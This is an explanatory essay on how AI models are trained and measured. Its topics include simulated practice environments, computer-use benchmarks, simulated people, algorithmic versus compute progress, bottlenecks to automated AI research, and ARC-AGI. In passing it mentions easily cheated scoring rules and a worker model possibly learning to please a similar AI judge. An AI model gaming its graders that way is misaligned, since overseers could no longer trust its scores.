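In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $2,000 per task, including a share of the cost of the copied software, $1 billion would buy half a million tasks. That budget is still much less than the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain expected OpenAI to spend on computation for research and development in 2026. More than 35 companies now sell environments, and one of them, Fleet, is valued at $750 million, according to Palazzolo's *‘Reinforcement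 Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*.

### Grindable tasks

AI models cannot get unlimited practice at every kind of work, however much money is spent. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that a task has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that a model can make many attempts at once in a simulator that behaves predictably and can replay the same situation. Board games met these conditions. Patel thinks these conditions matter because models learn so slowly from experience that they need about a million times as many training examples as a person does.

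AI models can practice coding at scale because a thousand copies of a model can each work on an identical copy of the same program. Success is just as easy to verify when shopping on Amazon, since the item either arrives or doesn't, but Amazon would soon detect and block a thousand automated shoppers making the same purchase. Barber and Denain report that Amazon has already blocked most AI agents and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool.

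Starting a business is much harder to practise. If a coding task takes ten minutes to attempt and score, a model can complete ten rounds, each building on the lessons of the last, in less than two hours. If a new business needs six months before anyone can judge it, ten rounds take five years. The coding model could complete about 263,000 rounds in that time.

Launching many businesses at once gives the model more examples per round but makes no round shorter. Giving 64 businesses $100,000 each would also cost $6.4 million. Even then, the results might be too noisy to learn from. If one strategy succeeds 10% of the time and another 12%, researchers would need about 3,800 businesses using each strategy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In a simulator, they could replay the same business with one decision changed. They can't do this in a real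 market, which also changes while the experiment is running. Patel gives court cases and elections as further examples.

Partial feedback can shorten the wait. An online shop may find out within days whether a lower price brings in more orders. But that price may bankrupt the shop a year later, so somebody has to know which early results are worth rewarding.

### Has computer use been slow to improve?

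Patel's main example is computer use, which he says has improved much more slowly than coding. He blames this partly on a shortage of good visual training data, but thinks people underrate another cause, the difficulty of repeating attempts.

The launch results of OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 support him. Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. The model scored 83.5% on a version of the older OSWorld test, whose tasks take about two minutes. By late November, Steel.dev listed much better results. The partial score in this table counts how many of the roughly 27 checkpoints per task a model passed.

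| Model | Who ran the test | Partial score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0's developers | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI, a co-developer of the test | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |

The test's developers changed some tasks and grading over the summer, so the rows are not strictly comparable, and Anthropic's modifications make the last row especially doubtful. Even without that row, the best completion rate rose by about half in five months. The models are also getting faster. OpenAI reports that on part of the test, GPT-6 Astra earned a partial score of 72.6% in roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol earned 65.7% in 75 minutes.

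So computer use is no longer improving slowly. This fits Patel's prediction that it would improve quickly once developers had good copies of applications to train on, although the scores don't measure how much of the gain came from such copies.

The test uses 31 copied websites because live sites change their layout, block automated visitors and cannot be reset, so it measures performance in a simulation. Results on real work are less impressive. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work in November 2026, and that none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released eight days earlier.

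In the launch tests, the models usually failed because they lost track of conditions in the request, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, or skipped the final check. They rarely failed because they could not operate the software. They used less than 7% of their computing budget to find and fix their own errors. Short exercises give a model little practice at avoiding or fixing such mistakes.

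### Letting AI build the practice world

Patel expects AI systems to become good enough at coding to copy complicated applications themselves, which would make practice cheaper and be a useful coding exercise. For now the quality varies. A laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many suppliers have AI write "a buggy website which isn't useful". OSWorld 2.0's developers asked a language model to propose tasks and got unrealistic files, unrelated steps strung together and scoring rules that were easy to cheat. They used its suggestions only for ideas, and a small group of trained people created about 90% of the final tasks.

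Ge, Peng and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) went further and had language models create almost everything. In *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation*, they built computers for 1,000 imaginary workers. For each one, a model expands a short description of a person into a career, current projects, colleagues and filing habits. It then plans the files and creates them in order, so that later documents build on earlier ones. One computer belongs to a financial adviser in Denver. Her spreadsheet of expected returns draws on a report from the investment company Vanguard, and her client portfolios draw on the spreadsheet.

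A second model assigns this person about a month of work and invents the people involved, some of whom have information the worker has to ask for. The adviser's new client has account statements that list his international holdings as 18% in one place and 16.3% in another, and the adviser's junior colleague sometimes mixes up units. A third model plays the adviser, plans each week, carries out each day's work and deals with replies. On average, a simulated month takes 8.6 hours and more than 2,000 steps.

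To test whether this experience was useful, Ge and colleagues had a model review 900 of the simulations and write advice for each occupation. The advice for financial analysts, for example, was to reopen the original spreadsheet before quoting a figure from it. The model that did the work was unchanged and received the advice as extra instructions. On the other 100 computers, its average score rose from 61.6% to 68.6%, and it improved on 83 of them. Advice drawn from only ten computers did not help, probably because it covered too few occupations.

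The advice also helped on GDPVal, a separate set of 220 professional tasks that take the model about 17 minutes each. The model with advice won 105 comparisons, lost 67 and tied the rest. A difference that large would be very unlikely if the advice had no effect.

These gains are modest. The simulated workers, clients and judges were closely related Claude models, so some of the advice may have taught the worker to produce what such a judge rates highly. GDPVal reduces this worry because people wrote its tasks and scoring guides, but Claude chose the winners there too. A better test would be to have real financial advisers and their clients compare outputs produced with and without the advice.

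### Learning on the job

Patel's preferred solution is for models to learn from the work they do for customers. He estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's computation goes into serving users, and says this computation currently does almost nothing to improve the model. Yet customers' work shows what organisations are really like and which mistakes the model makes in them. He compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who reads endless case studies but has never been allowed to take an internship.

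Optimists about the current approach reply that a model could learn a job as a new employee does, without changing permanently, if it can keep six months of experience in its *context*, the text it can consult while working. Patel doubts that developers can keep enlarging the context as experience from millions of users accumulates. He also points out that people compress what they learn, which helps them apply it elsewhere, so he wants the lessons to go into the model's weights.

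Learning from customers would provide more examples. If 10,000 new businesses used the same model and tried the two strategies above at random, one six-month round would be enough to compare the strategies. But the round would still take six months, and businesses would have to share records of their work. Ge and colleagues built artificial computers partly because such records are private and costly to collect.

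### Does simulated practice carry over?

The laboratories are betting that they don't need a simulator for every job. They hope a model trained on millions of checkable tasks will learn general skills, such as recovering from mistakes and making progress on a vague goal, and use them to run a business without having practised it. Patel calls it an open question whether this will work.

Some evidence supports the bet. Patel accepts that models have become able to work on harder problems for longer as this kind of training has grown, and the advice from the synthetic computers helped with quite different tasks. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at controlling robots, including on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. This is a striking example of transfer if it holds up, but the claim is the company's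 own, and training on closely related tasks could explain some of the improvement.

Other evidence suggests that transfer is limited. A founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to produce but transfer less well to other skills. Claude Opus 4.8 handled most two-minute computer tasks and failed most of the long ones. Patel also cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when given long ones. Patel argues that if practice on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for long ones, office exercises are unlikely to prepare it to build a company. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark, which was about the length of text a model can handle, not business skill.

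Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, has said he is "bullish on environments" but "bearish on reinforcement learning specifically" (Dataconomy, 2025). A good simulator could therefore remain useful even if developers replace reinforcement learning with a better training method. Karpathy has invested in Prime Intellect, a company that hosts environments, so he has a financial interest in their success.

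### Simulated people

Office work and business also involve other people, so a simulator has to predict what they will do. Errors in those predictions create a sim-to-real gap. If a simulated client accepts proposals that a real one would reject, a model that practises with it will learn to write bad proposals.

Social scientists used to simulate people with simple hand-written rules, such as "move house if too few neighbours are like you". Many now use language models instead. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, argue that this change is not another case of Sutton's bitter lesson, although it looks like one. In Sutton's examples, the general method and the hand-built one were designed for the same task. In chess, for instance, deep search and expert rules were both used to choose winning moves. A language model, however, learns to predict text, while the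 rules it replaces were meant to represent people with interests of their own.

Downes and colleagues think this matters most for cooperation, bargaining and punishment, which exist only because people can gain by acting against the group. A model that predicts a story about a fishing dispute is unaffected if the fish run out. They also argue that text usually records what someone did and what followed, but not what would have happened if they had acted differently, so it gives little information about how much each alternative was worth to that person.

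The technical argument is more convincing. A simulator doesn't need interests of its own to predict people who have them, and Downes and colleagues accept that a disinterested observer could model cooperation with any degree of accuracy. The chess transformer trained on Stockfish's scores played very well with no stake in winning. But it learned from a score for every legal move, including the ones nobody played, and records of negotiations contain no such scores.

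Downes and colleagues also ran a pilot experiment with 540 agents based on three language models. In groups of four, the agents chose how much to take from a shared store in each of eight rounds. In one version, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, added whatever it took, paid 20 units per round and dropped out if the reserve ran out. To survive, it had to take an average of

(8 × 20 − 50) / 8 = 13.75

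units per round. Between 22% and 32% of the agents, depending on the model, took too little and went bankrupt. When asked afterwards what they would do if others took various amounts, none of the surviving agents chose to take the maximum every time. In a well-known experiment with people, about 30% were free riders, who let others make the sacrifices.

The pilot is weak evidence, as Downes and colleagues acknowledge. The program mistakenly granted every request in full, so agents could not hurt each other by taking too much or free-ride on each other's restraint. The human experiment also used a different game. The bankruptcies are more interesting, because the agents that went bankrupt had held back to protect a shared store when doing so helped nobody. They may have been following the cooperative story in their instructions, or they may have got the arithmetic wrong.

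Comparisons with real people are more informative. Downes and colleagues cite Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues (2026), who found that groups of simulated people reproduced the overall course of human cooperation but not the differences between individuals. They also cite Chen (2026), who compared simulated customers with real purchases and found that the simulated customers talked much like real ones but got the important decisions wrong. A company could use simulated customers to practise polite conversation, but would be unwise to rely on them when setting prices.

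Better models do not reliably fix this. Naous and colleagues (2026) found that better assistants are not better at imitating users. Language models are not always too cooperative, however. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) reported that models trained to reason became free riders in some games. Li and Tao (2026) blame badly designed environments rather than text prediction. The pilot cannot settle that disagreement because its environment was faulty.

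Downes and colleagues still recommend language models for simulating how opinions, habits of speech and social conventions spread, where individual interests matter less. For bargaining and collective action, they propose training agents in games where each agent's choices have lasting consequences for itself. They add that such agents would have interests, though not necessarily human ones.

### A world bigger than the agent

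Even a good simulator of office life would have to leave most of the world out. In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the *big world hypothesis*, that an agent may be unable to store the best way to act in every situation because the world is so much larger than the agent. Such an agent can hold only an approximate model, and should keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is dealing with now.

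*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise by treating the agent as part of the world's own computation, like a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life. For example, if a world has 1,000 cells and the agent occupies 100, the agent can be in 2<sup>100</sup> different states and the rest of the world in 2<sup>900</sup>, so each state of the agent must stand for 2<sup>800</sup> different situations on average. Lewandowski and colleagues consider worlds without a size limit, where any finite agent faces the same problem. AIXI avoids it only by having unlimited computing power and being outside the world it models.

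They also show that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could, but only when its goal is *interactivity*, a measure of how well it keeps adapting its behaviour by learning to predict new things. This goal rewards continual learning by design, so the result doesn't prove that a model needs to keep learning to do office work well. In their experiments on an artificial task, standard deep networks struggled to sustain this kind of learning, while simpler linear networks got better at it as they grew.

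The hypothesis does not limit how useful an approximate model can be. The expense claim depends on a few dozen facts, and a copied desktop can contain all of them. A new business's success depends on competitors who change their plans in response to it, so a simulator based on last year's market may be wrong soon after the business opens.

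## How much of AI's progress came from computation, and how much from better algorithms?

AI developers have used more computation and better methods at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to their progress. Researchers usually compare the two by treating a better method as a saving in computation. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the computation, its *algorithmic efficiency* is three times as high. *Effective compute* combines both kinds of progress:

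effective compute = physical computation × algorithmic efficiency

For example, if a new training method is three times as efficient as last year's, a model trained with it using 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has the same effective compute as one trained with the old method using 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Most estimates of algorithmic progress also count improvements in training data, so the word "algorithmic" is a little misleading.

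### How fast has efficiency grown?

The best-known estimate covers language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared about 230 of them by how well they predict text. They started from a *scaling law*, an equation for a model's prediction error L:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the amount of training text, E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. The researchers then assumed that each parameter and each piece of text became more useful by a fixed percentage every year, and fitted those percentages to the data. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so the two gains multiply. If parameters and text each became twice as useful every 16 months, for example, the computation needed for a given error would halve every eight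 months.

The study estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months (95% confidence interval about 5 to 14 months), which makes methods about three times as efficient each year. Using updated data, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a much wider range for the same study, with efficiency growing between 1.5 and 64 times a year. It also notes a flaw in the study's approach, which assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time.

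Predicting text is only one skill. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 38 different tests and 179 models. No single test works for long, because weak models all fail a hard one and strong models all pass an easy one. But enough models had taken several tests for the researchers to place every model on one scale of capability, C. They assumed that

C = k ln F + b

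where F is the training computation in FLOP and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they looked at families of Llama models from the company Meta, since models in the same family differ in size but share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. To gain as much from computation alone, developers would have needed e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six, times as much of it every year.

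This result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of about 4 per year, and the Llama 3.1 family about 20. The full range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. It measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model falls. For each of several capability levels, it finds the models that set a new low for the training computation needed to reach that level, and fits a line through them. The median rate is a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

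The lines are based on very few models, and one of them implies an improvement of 30,000 times a year. In the comments on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, the full version of the analysis, a reader suggested that two unusually inefficient models caused the high rates. The author removed both and still got rates of 16 and 44 times a year. The reader withdrew that objection but still thought the method was unreliable. The author expected an improvement of 20 times in the following year, with a range from 2 to 200.

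Catching up is easier than leading, partly because of *distillation*, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. That 3% leaves out the computation used to train the larger model, so part of the apparent gain in efficiency is computation that somebody else already did. MIRI's rates are useful for predicting how soon a capability will require little computation, but they are of little use for explaining how the leading models improved.

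### Dividing the credit

Suppose physical computation grows fivefold a year, as in the largest recent training runs, and efficiency grows sixfold. Effective compute then grows 5 × 6 = 30 times a year. Because the two rates multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which add. The share due to algorithms is

ln 6 / ln 30 = 53%

| Source of the estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Share due to algorithms |
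|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 41% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times (1–50) | 53% (0–71%) |
| Best guess in the Epoch AI article | 10 times (2–50) | 59% (30–71%) |

The central estimates suggest a fairly even split, but the ranges allow almost any share up to about 70%. The 2024 study also divided the credit according to how much each factor had reduced the models' errors, with 60–95% going to larger models and more data and only 5–40% to algorithms.

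Genewein and colleagues also separate cheaper computation from higher spending. They estimate that the computation a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Multiplied together, these give combined growth of about 11 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 45% of that growth, spending for 38% and cheaper computation for 17%.

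### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training small language models with and without certain improvements. Most of the improvements individually saved less than half the computation. Their gains also overlapped, so together they made training 7.9 times as efficient, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

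The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, with transformers. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023 and estimated a 352-fold gain.

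A second change mattered more at large scale. Developers had been following advice from 2020 to spend most of their extra computation on larger models, until researchers found in 2022 that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. By 2023 this correction contributed another factor of 3.7. All the other changes together contributed a factor of 2.6, bringing the combined factor to about 3,360. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the logarithm of that combined factor.

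The credit can't be divided cleanly when a new algorithm's advantage depends on the amount of computation. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, but its advantage doubles whenever computation grows tenfold, so at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP it is 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, times as efficient. Two developers who switch methods and scale up in different orders end up with the same model. The one who switches first sees no benefit from the switch, so computation seems to deserve all the credit, while the one who scales up first sees a 128-fold algorithmic gain.

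The yearly rate is misleading for the same reason. If computation grows fivefold a year, the method's advantage over the old one grows by 62% a year even if nobody invents anything. In a similar example from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of a recent variety of transformer rises by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers, because it is always about twice as efficient as those.

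These results fit Sutton's view that the most valuable methods are the ones that make good use of extra computation. They conflict with Genewein and colleagues' view that the gains came largely from many small changes. But none of the experiments used more than about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so the estimates for 2023 extend the trend by at least four orders of magnitude, and a small error in the trend would change the total a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better training data themselves.

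Data may be the largest factor left out of a comparison between computation and algorithms. Epoch AI points out that the language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, though they were released almost six years apart. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, the later model would be about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI attributes much of the difference to carefully selected and artificially generated training text. It adds that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains that depend on scale.

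### Old and new programs on old and new computers

In older areas of computing, researchers can test hardware and algorithms separately by running old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this with SAT solvers, which are programs that solve problems such as 3-SAT. They found a working computer from 1999 and gave three old and three new solvers the same 200 problems, with 15 minutes for each.

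| Problems solved, out of 200 | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 37–73 | 71–93 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 77–106 | 188–195 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have been at least as important as better hardware.

The gains from faster computers and better algorithms also depended on each other. Old solvers on the old computer solved 53 problems on average. Changing only the computer added 27, and changing only the solvers added 41. Changing both added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. This may be partly because programmers design new solvers for new machines. The winner of a 2019 competition solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, where it did worse than both of the other new solvers. A different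 set of problems might have given a different balance between computation and algorithms.

SAT solving is one of the areas where algorithms have improved a lot. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson of MIT, traces the history of 113 families of algorithms through 57 textbooks and more than 1,110 research papers, according to VentureBeat's *Improved algorithms may be more important for AI performance than faster hardware*. About half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in completely new ways. On problems of moderate size, 30–43% of the families had improved at least as much as hardware.

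Problem size matters because a better algorithm often changes how fast the work grows as the problem gets larger. Sorting a list of n items by comparing every item with every other takes about n² steps, while good methods take about n log<sub>2</sub> n. The better method is about 100 times as fast for 1,000 items and more than 30 million times as fast for a billion. In MIT News' *How quickly do algorithms improve*, Thompson says algorithms matter substantially more than hardware once problems reach billions or trillions of data points. The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM is a similar effect, although researchers found it by experiment and cannot yet derive it from theory.

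### Can researchers make up for a shortage of computation?

Researchers also need computation to find better algorithms, as Moravec pointed out. The blog post *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* considers the possibility that computation is their main limit. If so, much of the progress that these studies credit to algorithms came indirectly from hardware. Alternatively, good researchers may be able to make up for a lack of hardware by choosing their experiments more carefully.

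Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A common formula for the research output F from computation K and researchers' labour L, if both are equally important, is

F = (½K<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + ½L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

Suppose computing power (K) and the number of researchers (L) both start at 1, and L then grows to 100 while K stays the same. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 2, output grows about 30-fold. If σ is ½, output does not even double, however many researchers are added. This matters for predictions that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves and improve very rapidly, because such systems would greatly increase the supply of researchers but not of chips.

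Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If the companies could easily replace people with computation, they should have shifted strongly towards it, and they did. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, which implies that computation and people are good substitutes.

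But experiments may be useful only if they are nearly as large as the company's best models. Experiments this large became more expensive over the same period, because the models grew faster than computation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu measured computation by the number of these experiments a company could run, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

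Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both use only 27 yearly observations, and the staff figures include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no data on research computation for most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, although the second estimate is supposed to measure how companies responded to the cost of those experiments.

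Papers from 2026 so far describe the possible bottlenecks better than they measure them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) names four: people to do the research tasks that AI cannot, and computation to run experiments, run the AI researchers and train new models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the first and leaves out computation for experiments and training. In its model, AI can improve either by doing more research with the same computation or by taking over more of the tasks. Different research tasks cannot easily replace each other, so speeding up the AI's work has limited value while people still have to do some of the tasks. For instance, if a tenth of a project's time goes on steps that only people can do, automating the rest can make the project at most ten times as fast.

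There is little direct evidence from automated research. Whitfill and Wu mention that DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. If methods become three times as efficient every year, the field gains that much in about three days. A better test would give automated researchers different amounts of computation and compare what they discover. The results on scale suggest that they would need a lot of computation, since a method like the transformer may look only slightly better than the alternatives until somebody tries it in a large training run.

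### ARC-AGI

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Each puzzle in his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few examples of a coloured grid before and after some change, such as filling in every closed shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so practising on one should help little with the next.

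Brute force still worked better than Chollet had intended. The program that won the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples. Between them, the contest's entries solved 49% of the puzzles, which Chollet took as a sign that many were open to this kind of search. But such a search soon runs into the combinatorial explosion.

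Language models that reason before they answer did much better, but at a higher cost. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% at about $20 per puzzle, according to the first estimate by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. With 172 times as much computation it scored 87.5%. By 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was scoring 98% at $0.52 per puzzle. The lower cost does not prove that newer models learn more efficiently in Chollet's sense. They may have better methods, but they have also had more training, perhaps including practice on similar puzzles, and the price per puzzle does not include the cost of that training.

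The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and goal by acting, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. People can solve all the games, while the best AI model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. On 3 September the foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

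The difference came from the *harness*, the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its actions. The foundation's standard harness works the same way for every company's models, so 62.7% is the figure to use when comparing models. The other harness let Astra use features OpenAI designed to manage what information stays available to the model during a long game. Better software can explain the 37-point gap, but training computation cannot, because both runs used the same trained model. However, the two runs may also have used different amounts of test-time compute.

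Either score shows that Astra can learn an unfamiliar game from limited experience, which is much closer to what Chollet wanted to measure than the 2020 program search was. But the score counts only actions in the game, so a system that does an enormous amount of computation before each move can score as well as one that finds the answer immediately.
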